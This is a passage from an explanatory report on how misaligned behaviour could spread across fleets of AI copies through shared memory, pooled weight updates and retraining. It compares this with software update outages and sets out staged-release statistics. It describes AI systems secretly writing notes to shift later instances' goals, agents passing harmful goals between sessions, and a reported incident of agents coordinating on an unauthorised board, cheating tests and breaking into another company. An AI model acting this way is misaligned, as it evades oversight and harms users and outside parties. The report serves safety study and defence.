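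Transfer between different model families is much weaker. Cloud and colleagues found none from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials with small open models to see how much a shared start matters. When teacher and student were both the same Pythia model, 97% of students gave a higher probability to the teacher's favourite animal than any student in the comparison group did, and the typical increase among them was 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and another family, OLMo, only 14% of students did, and the typical increase was 2.5 points. Some transfer can therefore occur without a shared start.

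The effect can also depend on the training method. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and found subliminal learning with low-rank adaptation, which adds a few new weights, but not when training adjusted all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find it when training adjusted all the weights, but in a model about 50 times smaller. It is therefore hard to know whether the large-scale retraining of a commercial model would pass on traits in the same way.

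### What would pooling change?

All of these experiments involved either a single agent or model, or a teacher and a student. Combining their results with what is known about pooling can produce only informed guesses.

Pooling would probably make rare events matter sooner. Suppose an agent happens to give a refund like the generous one about once in 60 rounds. In a fleet of 1,000 agents, that would happen about 17 times per round. With a shared memory, the first of these incidents could affect every agent. The memory would also contain notes from agents that had turned down similar refunds without trouble, and those might outweigh the note about the generous refund. But if the software gave priority to notes from highly rated conversations, the note about the generous refund would have more influence.

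Pooling could also fill the gap that Zhao and colleagues identified. One agent doing harmless work may never see a good reason to refuse, but in a large fleet some copies will receive harmful requests, and the others could learn from their refusals. Sharing those refusals might also make every copy too quick to refuse.

If copies pooled changes to their weights, averaging them would not remove a small shift that ordinary work produces in every copy. The tendency to act, which appeared in all seven of Zhao and colleagues' models, might be such a shift. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes this case mathematically, but it assumes that a hidden trait pushes every update in the same direction and does not measure this in a real fleet. If the assumption holds, a developer would also find the trait more easily in the combined update than in any single copy's.

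Diluting bad examples with good ones is less reassuring when the bad ones all come from one kind of work. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues still found misalignment in coding-like contexts when only 5% of the training data was insecure code. Copies that learned mostly from good conversations and partly from careless programming could behave well almost everywhere but badly when asked to write code, which is most of what a coding assistant does.

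## Can one copy pass its own goals to the others?

In most of the cases so far, no copy was trying to teach the others anything. A copy that picked up a goal of its own might try, because other copies could keep working towards that goal after its session ended. Alex Mallen set out this worry in May 2025 in *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research. No AI is known to have spread a long-term goal of its own through a fleet. But agents have passed on goals that researchers gave them, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents took up each other's aims through a store that nobody had set up for that purpose.

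### From one note to a fleet

Mallen imagines an AI that, in some contexts, dislikes how its developer handles the welfare of AI systems. It usually does nothing important about this, but occasionally an instance secretly writes a note in shared memory to make later instances care more about the issue. It keeps the note secret because it expects the developer to object to the cost. If such notes keep strengthening the concern in later instances, it could eventually motivate them to try to take power over the company.

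The disposition can be very rare at the start. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, an ambitious goal might need to arise only once, perhaps by chance or because someone gave the AI an unusually ambitious task. Suppose one session in a million produces such a note. A developer that tests 10,000 sessions before release has about a 1% chance of seeing one, but a fleet that runs a million sessions a day will produce about one a day.

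The note also has to last, and other instances have to read it. Shared memory files are the obvious place for it, but codebases and workplace chats that many agents use would also work. So would frequent weight updates, if the developer trains on recent conversations and projects so that the AI can recall them. Ordinary retraining on people's reactions is a poorer channel, because those reactions determine what training strengthens, and an instance can't easily use them to pass on a particular idea. By this reasoning, the retraining that taught Composer to avoid difficult edits could spread a habit more easily than a deliberate message.

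Most notes don't spread, so the argument also needs a reason why this one would. An instance that wants to change how people treat AI systems over the next ten years needs other instances to continue the work, whereas one that likes short variable names loses nothing if tomorrow's instances prefer long ones. Mallen therefore expects values concerned with long-term influence to be the most likely to be passed on, and many such values are dangerous.

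Given enough time, even a small advantage would be enough for a goal to spread. Suppose that one note in a million carries the goal, and that each nightly rewrite of the memory multiplies the odds that a note carries it by 1.1. After about 145 nights, half of all notes would carry the goal. If each rewrite multiplied the odds by 0.9, the goal would die out. Much of the disagreement about Mallen's argument is about whether this multiplier is above or below 1.

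### Why tests before release could miss it

Tests before release examine a checkpoint that has not yet accumulated the memories it will have in use. In Mallen's story, that checkpoint may be well behaved. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* contrasts this case with the more familiar worry that training produces an AI with hidden aims. Such an AI would need considerable skill to behave well in nearly every test and then act differently in use. An AI that acquires its goal after release has nothing to hide during those tests, so this danger could appear in less capable systems.

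The tests may also lack the conditions that bring the goal out. An agent might consider an ambitious strategy only when it has plenty of computing power, real people to influence and a project that lasts for months. A developer could fill a test memory with as many notes as the real one will eventually hold, but Mallen doubts that a developer could simulate the many rounds in which agents keep some notes and drop others. Repeating the tests while the system is in use would help, but it takes resources that the testing team may already need for the next model.

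Redwood Research cites the period when Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X as a real example of a trait spreading between instances through the internet. The episode shows that behaviour can change after release without a new checkpoint. But it is weak evidence that ambitious goals could spread the same way, because a persona is not a long-term plan and Grok used this one openly.

### Would ambitious notes win?

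Sceptics reply that selection among notes is probably weaker than selection in training. Training can adjust billions of weights over many thousands of steps, whereas a note can only influence a model whose weights already give it a fairly stable character. It might be hard even to deliberately write a note that turned a well-behaved model into a schemer. If training has not produced an AI that seeks power, a few months of note-keeping probably won't either.

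Long-term goals are also harder to spread because their benefits take longer to show. A note that speeds up daily work can be found useful hundreds of times a year, while one that helps only over a six-month project can be tested about twice. The notes that spread should therefore be the ones that look useful quickly, and some of those will recommend cutting corners. On this view, shoddy work and reward hacking will spread through memory long before long-term ambitions do, because developers already see both in training. The customer-service agent that learned to give refunds in exchange for high ratings fits this prediction well.

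Defenders of the argument answer that a training exercise affects almost nothing outside itself, whereas work after release continues, so an agent on a real project has reason to care what later instances will do with it. An agent with a long-term goal could also spread that goal on purpose, rather than depend on a note surviving by chance. And if a company runs many copies that learn separately, most may turn out harmless, but one bad copy could influence the rest.

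The sceptics seem to have the stronger argument when current models share text notes. Their argument is weaker when memories are stored as raw neural activations or changes to the weights, because the model's fixed character then offers less protection.

### Ideas designed to spread

Papadopoulos and colleagues, whose agents exchanged ideas in pairs, also tested a team of six coding agents on a shared project. One agent had instructions to persuade the others to support a cause. Another AI model had refined those instructions over several generations, keeping the versions that spread best. Agents running Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 adopted the cause of AI dominance over humans and wrote it into their memories. Those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not. Few ideas spread when the first agent could reach only one teammate, which then had to persuade the others.

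In the tests with pairs, agents that stored the idea in a file that loads automatically at the start of every session passed it on 55% of the time. Agents that stored it in some other file passed it on only 17% of the time, mostly because they failed to do so in the next session.

Some ideas also kept spreading just as well after their original content had faded. In these cases, selection preserved the instruction to pass the message on but not the goal. This is a problem for Mallen's claim, because a fleet might end up with notes that spread well but no longer contain any dangerous instructions.

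The researchers call the risk "real but currently limited". Agents with tasks to do were harder to persuade than idle ones, partly because agents carrying the idea got distracted and failed to mention it. The same methods failed on a simulated social network, and the researchers found no case of an idea spreading very successfully through real posts on Moltbook. Agents given the short warning were almost immune, and they often persuaded the carrier to remove the idea from its own file.

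But Papadopoulos and colleagues paired every idea with an explicit instruction to spread it. They did not test whether a goal alone could motivate an AI to spread it, and they leave ideas that arise naturally to future work.

Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, looked for influence that the agents never put into words, much like subliminal learning but without training. They first tried every three-digit number to find those that made a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, more likely to name a particular animal. They then told the first of six agents to love one of these numbers and spread that love, and had the agents talk in a chain. They discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal. With numbers linked to lions, the first agent named the lion about 20 times as often as it did with random numbers. The second agent named it about six times as often, and the last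 about twice as often.

The effect on honesty was tiny. In a chain of three agents, the researchers compared numbers chosen to make the model more truthful with numbers chosen to make it less truthful. Accuracy on questions about common misconceptions differed by an average of 1.0 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 for the third. An influence that weakens at each step is unlikely to take over a large fleet by passing along a chain, although one agent that talked to all the others would avoid most of the weakening. The conference listing of *Thought Virus* replaces "Viral Misalignment" in the subtitle with "Spreading Subliminal Biases", which describes the results better.

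### A goal left for a later session

Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, came closer to Mallen's scenario because some of their agents were not told to pass anything on. Each run had two sessions. In the first, a system prompt made the agent misaligned. The agent lacked a tool, permission or opportunity it needed to act on its aim, but it could write to a persistent memory. The second session started with a neutral system prompt, an unrelated task and the same memory, and the harmful action was now possible.

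A run counted as a success only if the first agent's note carried the goal and the second agent then took the harmful action. The researchers tested 11 models in 20 scenarios, usually with the same model in both sessions, and repeated each combination eight times. In one of the milder scenarios, an email assistant rewrote a message that its user had asked it to send unchanged. In a more serious one, a bank's agent froze an innocent customer's account and reported the customer for fraud.

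The first agent's prompt came in two versions. One stated the goal explicitly and sometimes suggested that it would have to survive into later sessions. The other described only what the agent valued, for example that its continued operation was essential to its users. The table shows how often the second agent carried out the goal.

| | Explicit goal | Values only |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 58% | 18% |
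| Scenarios with inherently harmful actions | 48% | 14% |
| Scenarios with actions that were wrong in context | 68% | 22% |
| Lowest rate for a model | 21% (Claude Opus 5) | 4% (Mistral Medium) |
| Highest rate for a model | 85% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 62% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

These figures cover ten models and exclude Claude Fable 5, because its provider's safety filters blocked 15 of the 20 scenarios. It also passed on a goal in at least one of the other five.

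As a control, the researchers ran the same pairs of sessions with a neutral prompt in the first session, and no agent pursued the harmful goal. In the bank scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro froze the innocent customer's account in none of the eight control runs, but in seven of eight runs with each of the two misaligned prompts. The second agent's task and tools were therefore not enough to cause the behaviour without the note.

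The notes could also stay effective after many unrelated sessions. In ten combinations of model and scenario, the researchers inserted up to 100 such sessions before the second agent's turn. Memory grew substantially in eight of these, and in five of the eight the goal kept nearly its full success rate. The success rate fell in the other three, which involved the most harmful goals of the set. The researchers think that each extra session gave the model another chance to recognise such a goal as harmful. Switching to a different model didn't reliably help, since in half of the pairings they tried, the new model acted on the note at least as often as the model that wrote it.

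Das and colleagues compared defences on the same 156 combinations of model and scenario. The success rate was 71% with no defence, 34% when another model screened each note, and 11% when they removed the memory tool and only ordinary files carried over. They argue that this kind of spread is harder to stop than an idea from a stranger, because the second agent treats the note as part of its own trusted record. It is unclear whether the short warning that worked so well for Papadopoulos and colleagues would help here, because neither of these defences used it.

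For each model and scenario, the researchers searched automatically for a prompt that produced the behaviour and then measured how often the most effective one worked. These rates therefore don't estimate how often an ordinary AI would do this. Some prompts in the values-only group also came close to giving a hint, such as one describing an agent that keeps working notes because similar environments will come up again. The researchers claim only that the behaviour is possible, and they caution that misalignment acquired in training might work differently.

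It is also doubtful that the second agent adopted the goal in any deep sense. With explicit goals, it attempted the action in 72% of runs where the opportunity was present, but also in 32% of runs where the opportunity was missing or unsuitable. This suggests that it was at least partly following an instruction without much thought about its purpose. Every run ended at this point, so the results don't show whether the second agent would have recruited a third, which would be necessary for the goal to spread through a fleet. They also don't show how the note would fare in a large pool, where it would have more readers but also more competition.

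### An unplanned message board

Aims have passed between many agents at once. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes training runs and security tests between May and July 2026 in which agents were supposed to work separately. On 12 May, one agent left a note in an internal service, asking the others for a missing file. The service gradually became a message board where agents from separate runs shared discoveries and divided up work. In July, some of these agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

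OpenAI lists four patterns that contributed to the incident, one of which was agents adopting goals from one another. One agent hesitated because it recognised that an action was unauthorised, then continued after another agent posted a go-ahead. Some abandoned their own tasks to collect information and access for the group. Others read the board and refused to join in, and a few acted to stop the group from transferring private data.

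The shared aim was mostly to cheat on tests, as the sceptics would have predicted. The main security test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Still, the agents that gathered access for the group's future use had gone somewhat beyond solving their current task, which is closer to what Mallen fears.

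At least part of the problem was probably in the weights. OpenAI found that unauthorised messaging between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. It believes the behaviour began when the model generalised from training in which agents were allowed to work as a team. If so, even copies that had never seen the board would share the habit. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service for other reasons, and this erased the messages. That removed the plans in them but could not remove a learned tendency to look for other agents, and agents had set up a new board by 8 July.

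People were slow to understand what was happening. One internal team noticed messages in late May, but the people who handled problems with the service in July did not realize the messages were important. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, was "not so surprised" that the agents had cooperated, since the industry encourages agents to work together. His company hosts message boards for that purpose.

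These agents ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have. In a later test with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. The incident is therefore a better guide to what could happen inside an AI company than to what ordinary customers should expect.

### Which companies assess this risk?

Redwood Research compared safety documents from five companies and found that only Anthropic's risk report for Claude Mythos discussed misalignment spreading during use. The documents for Google's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark did not, though Meta's included an overall assessment of the risk of losing control.

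A key part of Anthropic's case was that Mythos was not good enough at planning and carrying out long schemes to spread misalignment unnoticed. Redwood Research largely agrees about that model but expects this limitation to disappear soon. It also points out that the overall conclusions of Anthropic's report never return to the subject.

That comparison is out of date, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all since released newer models, and their latest reports may treat the subject differently. OpenAI, at least, was taking the problem much more seriously by the end of August. It had begun building training exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, including those from other agents. It also required monitoring of models' written reasoning in training and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

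These measures followed an incident, and they don't replace an assessment before release. Redwood Research wants such assessments to consider how stable an AI's motives will be throughout its use, instead of assuming they won't change.

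## How like a software update outage would it be?

Software companies often send the same update to millions of machines, and occasionally one breaks a large share of them at once. These outages are the closest large-scale precedent for a bad lesson spreading among AI copies that pool what they learn. They help explain how a fault can get past competent engineers and reach everyone, but they are less useful for predicting how soon anyone would notice a bad lesson or how hard the damage would be to repair.

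### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security product that watches customers' computers for signs of attack. Its sensor, the part installed on each computer, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New versions of the sensor's code go first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to all customers, who can choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike sends new rules for recognising attacks separately, in small files that go out quickly because attackers keep changing their methods. It treated these files as settings, not code, and did not release them in stages.

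The fault behind the outage of 19 July 2024 dated from February, when CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of the sensor, which could use a new kind of rule. The definition of this kind of rule listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why nobody noticed. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st place, and because a wildcard matches anything, the sensor didn't need to look up that input. The four rules that CrowdStrike released in March and April didn't use the 21st input either.

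On 19 July CrowdStrike prepared two more rules, one of which had a specific value for the 21st input. The Content Validator, which checks rule files before release, used the same definition, under which the sensor would supply 21 inputs, so it passed the file. The company relied on that check, on a stress test from March and on the success of the earlier rules. At 04:09 UTC it released the file to every Windows machine that was online with version 7.11 or later. Customers who deliberately stayed a version or two behind still received it if their version was in that range. When a sensor tried to read the 21st input, it read past the end of a list of 20, and Windows crashed.

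CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the update had hit about 8.5 million Windows machines. The withdrawal protected machines that connected later, but many that had already crashed kept crashing at every restart because the sensor loads early when Windows starts. Someone had to repair these machines by hand. It took ten days for about 99% of the sensors to come back online.

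CrowdStrike then fixed the fault at several points. It corrected the number of inputs, made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it, and added checks to the validator. It also began testing every new rule, including with real values in place of wildcards. CrowdStrike now sends rule files to a canary group first and then to progressively wider groups, pausing after each step to check for problems, and customers can decide when and where to accept them. The staged release would probably have made the biggest difference. The faulty file crashed machines soon after they received it, so if CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of them and waited an hour, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

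### Cloudflare and Google Cloud

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, had an outage on 18 November 2025 that involved a machine-learning model. The model scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. It depends on a file that lists the features, or traits of a request, that it uses for scoring. Software rebuilt this file from a database every five minutes and sent it to the whole network so that the company could react quickly to new kinds of bot.

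Cloudflare (2025) traces the failure to a change to the database's permissions at 11:05 UTC, which made the query that builds the file return duplicate rows. The file more than doubled in size and exceeded a limit of 200 features, which crashed the software that routes traffic. Customers' sites began returning errors at 11:28. Engineers were still applying the permissions change to the database part by part, so each new file was good or bad depending on which part produced it. The network kept recovering and failing again, and staff at first suspected an attack. They stopped producing new files at 14:24 and had restored an old one everywhere by 14:30, although some services took until 17:06 to recover.

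Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 also began with data. Google had added new code to Service Control, the system that checks whether a customer's request is within its permitted limits. According to Google's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025), the company released this code region by region, but the faulty part could run only after a certain kind of policy change. No such change happened during the release, so the faulty part never ran. On 12 June someone added a policy with blank fields, and Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again. Google had not put the new code behind a feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn a feature on for a few projects at a time. In ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, the company says a flag would have exposed the fault before it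 reached customers.

A second outage, on 5 December, affected about 28% of the applications on Cloudflare's network for 25 minutes. Cloudflare then decided to release settings in phases, as it already did with software, according to InfoQ (2026). In May, it announced that this work was complete (*Code Orange*, 2026).

### Microsoft's dormant fault

The most comparable outage of 2026 started much more slowly. On 12 November, Microsoft's email service and many of its other online products failed for almost 24 hours. People in more than 70 countries reported problems, and Britain's National Health Service rescheduled some procedures, according to *Microsoft Says Services Fully Restored After Outage Roiled World* (Day, Anderson and Constantz, 2026). Microsoft said AI agents were not involved in the outage.

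A July update to the gateway servers that pass traffic to the email service caused the outage. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports that the update passed its load tests and then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. But the tests had concentrated on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the fault was worse on newer machines with more cores. Microsoft (2026) lists three conditions that triggered it: some servers were out of service for maintenance, traffic from another product had moved to the same gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. The company considers this combination normal, and healthy servers would have coped with it.

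Once the first servers stopped responding, their traffic moved to others with the same fault, which then failed too. Within two hours more than 80% of the gateway servers were down. Microsoft's usual rollback tools could not quickly undo a change made months earlier, so engineers had to write a new update that restored the old behaviour.

A staged release would probably not have prevented this outage, because even a full release had run for months without exposing the fault.

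### Where the comparison holds

A fleet of AI instances running one checkpoint is at least as uniform as CrowdStrike's customers were. The machines that crashed differed in hardware, settings and installed programs, but they all ran a sensor with the same missing input. Mac and Linux computers were unaffected. Instances of one model can have different instructions and tools, but they have no equivalent of a different operating system to protect some of them from a fault in the weights.

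The fast route for data is another similarity, and it may be the most useful one. CrowdStrike, Cloudflare and Google all released code cautiously and settings more quickly, even though a bad settings file could do just as much damage. CrowdStrike's AI models were part of its sensor, so new ones went through the same staged release as code. Pooled learning through retraining would put new model weights on the faster schedule used for settings. Cursor tests every new Composer checkpoint before deploying it, but a five-hour cycle leaves little time to watch how it performs in a canary group. Notes in shared memory are even easier to mistake for harmless data. A company might spend weeks approving a new model and then let a nightly process rewrite the notes that guide its work.

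These companies had good reasons to deliver updates quickly. Cloudflare's bot detector would be less useful if its information were a week old, and Cursor's training method works best on data from the current checkpoint. Slow delivery also delays repairs. A Microsoft memo quoted in Claims Journal's *Microsoft Declares 'Code Red' After Historic Outage, Internal Memos Show* (2026) describes another recent incident in which an urgent fix took five to six days to reach every server. Microsoft now wants to be able to deploy its most urgent security fixes safely worldwide within an hour. An AI developer would face the same conflict, since a waiting period that stops bad lessons from spreading also delays the lesson that corrects them. A partial solution is to make every new update wait but allow an immediate return to an earlier version that has already run without trouble.

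CrowdStrike's trust in its validator resembles using AI copies to check other copies. The validator took the number of inputs from the same faulty definition as the rule, so its approval was no independent evidence that the sensor could handle the file. CrowdStrike's four earlier releases provided little reassurance because none of them had used the 21st input. Similarly, a developer whose last 100 updates caused no trouble has learned something about ordinary updates, but perhaps nothing about a lesson that matters only in a rare situation.

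### Where it breaks down

When a computer crashes, its owner notices at once. Cloudflare's automated tests detected the problem three minutes after the first errors, although finding the cause took much longer. A bad lesson can be harder to notice, because the AI instance that learned it keeps working and its output can look better than before.

Cloudflare's outage included a quieter failure. Some customers were still on an older version of its traffic software, which kept running when it received the oversized file but gave every request a bot score of zero. As a result, websites that blocked likely bots turned away large numbers of real visitors. This error was still extreme and easy to notice. If the file had made the scores only slightly too lenient, a few more bots would have got through and the fault might have lasted for weeks.

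The time it takes to notice a bad lesson can matter far more than the time it takes to replace it. Suppose the lesson makes a fleet take *a* harmful actions a day, that nobody notices for D days, and that the developer then needs R days to restore good weights. The total number of harmful actions is:

a(D + R)

If coding assistants release 1,000 unscanned programs a day, and nobody notices for 60 days and the rollback takes another day, they will release 61,000 in total. Halving the rollback time would prevent 500 of those releases, while halving the time to notice would prevent 30,000. CrowdStrike noticed and withdrew its file within 78 minutes. Its outage was so costly because the harm was immediate and the repairs were slow.

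Engineers can also read a faulty file, which they can't do with a neural network's weights. CrowdStrike's staff opened a memory record from a crashed machine and found 20 valid addresses followed by a 21st that did not point to valid memory. This showed them exactly what had gone wrong and what to change. Microsoft's engineers could restore one piece of old behaviour without discarding the other changes made since July. No one can reliably undo a single lesson in a neural network while keeping the rest, though this is often possible when the lesson is a note in shared memory.

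But readable files don't guarantee a quick diagnosis. Cloudflare's staff took about two hours to become confident that the feature file was the cause. During Microsoft's outage, according to Claims Journal, engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 separate chats and struggled to keep track of their theories and decisions. These teams knew from the start that something was badly wrong, whereas a developer whose AI copies were subtly misguided might have to work out whether there was a fault at all.

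An AI fleet could have a clear advantage only in recovery. Most commercial models run in data centres controlled by the developer or a cloud company, so nobody has to visit millions of machines. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about 24 hours, and users did not have to repair anything. Federated learning lacks some of this advantage because the weights are on people's own devices, and a phone that is switched off will keep the bad weights until it reconnects.

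But new weights don't undo what instances did with the old ones. CrowdStrike's customers had a similar problem, because their machines stayed broken after the company withdrew the file. But they could tell which machines were down, and the same simple repair worked on most of them. The unscanned programs would look like any others, and each might need a different repair or none. The developer would need a record of what every instance had done, as well as a provenance record of what went into the update. Some actions, such as sending a customer's private files to a stranger, couldn't be undone even with perfect records.

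### A fleet with one driver

Waymo's robotaxis show how a fleet can be withdrawn because of its judgement. The cars all run the same software, the Waymo Driver. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways. Three cars had entered a stretch of Route 101 closed for construction, and there had been a separate incident involving highway patrol vehicles, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order did not apply.

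Waymo issued two safety recalls, one for how its driverless vehicles handle closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person is directing traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 of the vehicles, though another report puts the number at 3,871. Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries connected with the closed lanes, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

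The regulator's order cited incidents involving about one car in a thousand. If four drivers at an ordinary taxi company had made these mistakes, the company could have retrained those four and left the rest on the road. But when every car runs the same software, a mistake by one is evidence about all of them. The shared software also let Waymo take the whole fleet off freeways while continuing to carry passengers on city streets. The developer of a general-purpose AI system might similarly stop every instance from approving code but let them all continue drafting emails, if it knew which kinds of work the bad lesson affected.

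The case shows how a fleet with a common fault can lose its permission to operate all at once. It is not evidence that the cars learned the fault on the job, because no pooled lesson is known to have caused these incidents. The cars may have shared a weakness from the start, as copies of a frozen model do.

It also suggests that errors of judgement are harder to fix than computer crashes. The regulator said that cars had continued to enter construction zones after Waymo took corrective steps in response to similar incidents in May. An earlier fix was meant to stop cars from driving past stopped school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that in November 2026 the federal road safety agency began to examine whether that fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it a year before. A larger fleet or closer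 scrutiny could also have produced more reports, so this does not prove that the fix failed. CrowdStrike could confirm its repair by checking that machines stayed on, but Waymo has to show that its cars will make the right decision around school buses in traffic and weather that may not match any test.

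## What can testing and staged release catch?

Staged release works best on faults that appear quickly and often, as CrowdStrike's did, but many bad lessons cause trouble slowly or rarely. A developer's chance of catching one in time depends mostly on how many uses the developer can monitor before the next update, and on whether it is measuring the right thing.

### The path of one update

If the coding assistant learned to skip the security scan, a careful developer would have several chances to stop that lesson before it reached every copy.

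The first comes before training, when people or software choose which sessions to learn from. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) studies this step with a small language model that does 30 tasks a day for a simulated user. A judge picks the attempts that become lessons, and training on those lessons each night adjusts a small set of added weights. The experiments compare five judges, and only one, the "oracle", has the true result of each attempt. Real developers have no oracle, but they can use crude rules, such as holding back any lesson that removes a safety step or comes from a single customer. Either rule would stop the "skip the scan" lesson.

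Next, the developer trains a new checkpoint and tests it. Cursor runs each Composer checkpoint through a set of tests that includes its own benchmark, CursorBench. Such tests would reveal the missing scan only if one of them checked for it. Thorough safety testing also costs too much to repeat continually, as Chan points out, so a developer might run a short set of tests on every update and the full set once a week.

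The developer can then run the new checkpoint silently beside the old one. Both receive the same real requests, but users see only the old checkpoint's answers. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes something similar for a system that ranks items for users, where the deployed model and the candidates under evaluation all learn from the same stream of user actions. Silent runs are harder with an agent, because its second step depends on the result of its first. If the silent copy chooses a different command from the live one, the developer has to simulate what that command would have done. A silent run also can't show how users would react to the new checkpoint's answers.

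After that, a canary group gets the new checkpoint while a comparison group stays on the old one. If nothing goes wrong, the developer widens the release in steps, perhaps to 5%, 25% and then everyone. The developer should decide beforehand which results will halt the release. OpenAI overruled its testers' doubts about GPT-4o. A rule set in advance, such as stopping if testers raise a concern nobody can explain, would have been harder to overrule.

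No developer appears to have described using this whole sequence for a model that learns from live use. Jackson and colleagues report tests on every checkpoint and A/B tests of Composer 1.5, but they don't mention a canary group for each update.

### How many uses does it take?

If a failure happens in a share p of uses, the chance of seeing none in n independent uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the developer needs this to be 5%, which gives:

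n ≈ 3/p

A failure that happens once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 uses to find. A canary group with 100,000 uses a day would reach that number in about seven hours. But somebody also has to recognise the failure. If users reported only one such failure in 50, the developer would need 1.5 million uses, or 15 days.

That calculation suits a new kind of failure, where a single case is enough to raise the alarm. More often the old checkpoint sometimes failed in the same way, and the developer wants to know whether the new one fails more. Let p₁ be the old failure rate and p₂ the new one. The number of uses needed in each group is about:

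n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. The formula squares the difference between the rates, so detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many uses. The table assumes 100,000 uses a day in each group.

| Rise in failure rate | Uses needed in each group | Time needed |
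|---|---|---|
| 1.0% to 2.0% | 2,300 | 33 minutes |
| 1.0% to 1.3% | 19,800 | 4.8 hours |
| 1.0% to 1.1% | 163,000 | 39 hours |
| 1.0% to 1.05% | 637,000 | 6.4 days |

A developer that updates every five hours could just about detect a rise to 1.3% before the next checkpoint was ready. To detect a rise to 1.1%, it would have to keep the canary group on one checkpoint for 39 hours, long enough for about eight updates. If it moved the group to each new checkpoint instead, it would be combining results from eight models and couldn't tell which one had gone wrong.

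So a developer choosing how fast to update also needs to work out how fast it can detect a problem. It could update less often, or enlarge the canary group. Enlarging the group enough to finish the 39-hour test in five hours would take about 780,000 uses a day and expose nearly eight times as many people to each untried checkpoint. The developer could also split its early users into two groups. One would run the fast cycle and supply the fresh data that Cursor's training method needs. The other would test every eighth checkpoint for the full 39 hours before the rest of the fleet received it.

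These figures are optimistic because they treat every use as independent. Suppose each user contributes 20 uses a day and the correlation between any two of one user's results is 0.05. By the same reasoning as for correlated copies, the developer needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many uses, which raises the 39 hours to 76.

False alarms are another problem. At about 1,750 updates a year, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 88 false alarms even if no update changed anything. Half of them, or about one every eight days, would look like a rise in failures, and engineers who have to investigate that often may start to ignore them. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would require about 355,000 uses in each group, which would take 85 hours.

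*X-split Argus* (2026) measured the effect of waiting on a system that predicts what people will click on. The new model's advantage over the existing system shrank by about 0.05 percentage points for each day that its training data aged, so a 39-hour wait would reduce it by less than a tenth of a point. The company settled on daily updates, although the results suggested that faster ones would help further. Sona's developers chose to send new weights to users every ten minutes. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for a coding assistant, so it is hard to judge whether a five-hour cycle is worth the loss of testing time.

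### Small losses that add up

Suppose each update makes the assistant 0.1% less likely to finish a job safely. With an update every five hours, there would be 48 updates in ten days, and its success rate would fall by nearly 5% (0.999⁴⁸ ≈ 0.953). Each update could still pass a comparison with the one before, as could each step in a gradual rise in clarifying questions.

A slow decline is much easier to detect against a fixed reference. If the assistant starts with a 90% success rate, the first update lowers it to 89.91%, and detecting that change would take about 1.75 million uses in each group. After 48 updates the rate is 85.8%, and detecting the difference from the original checkpoint would take only about 930 uses in each group.

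The developer needs to compare each checkpoint with the one just before it as well as with the original, because a sudden fault is easiest to trace between consecutive checkpoints. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) similarly recommends that testing plans for medical software that uses AI compare each modified device with both the original version and the last modified one.

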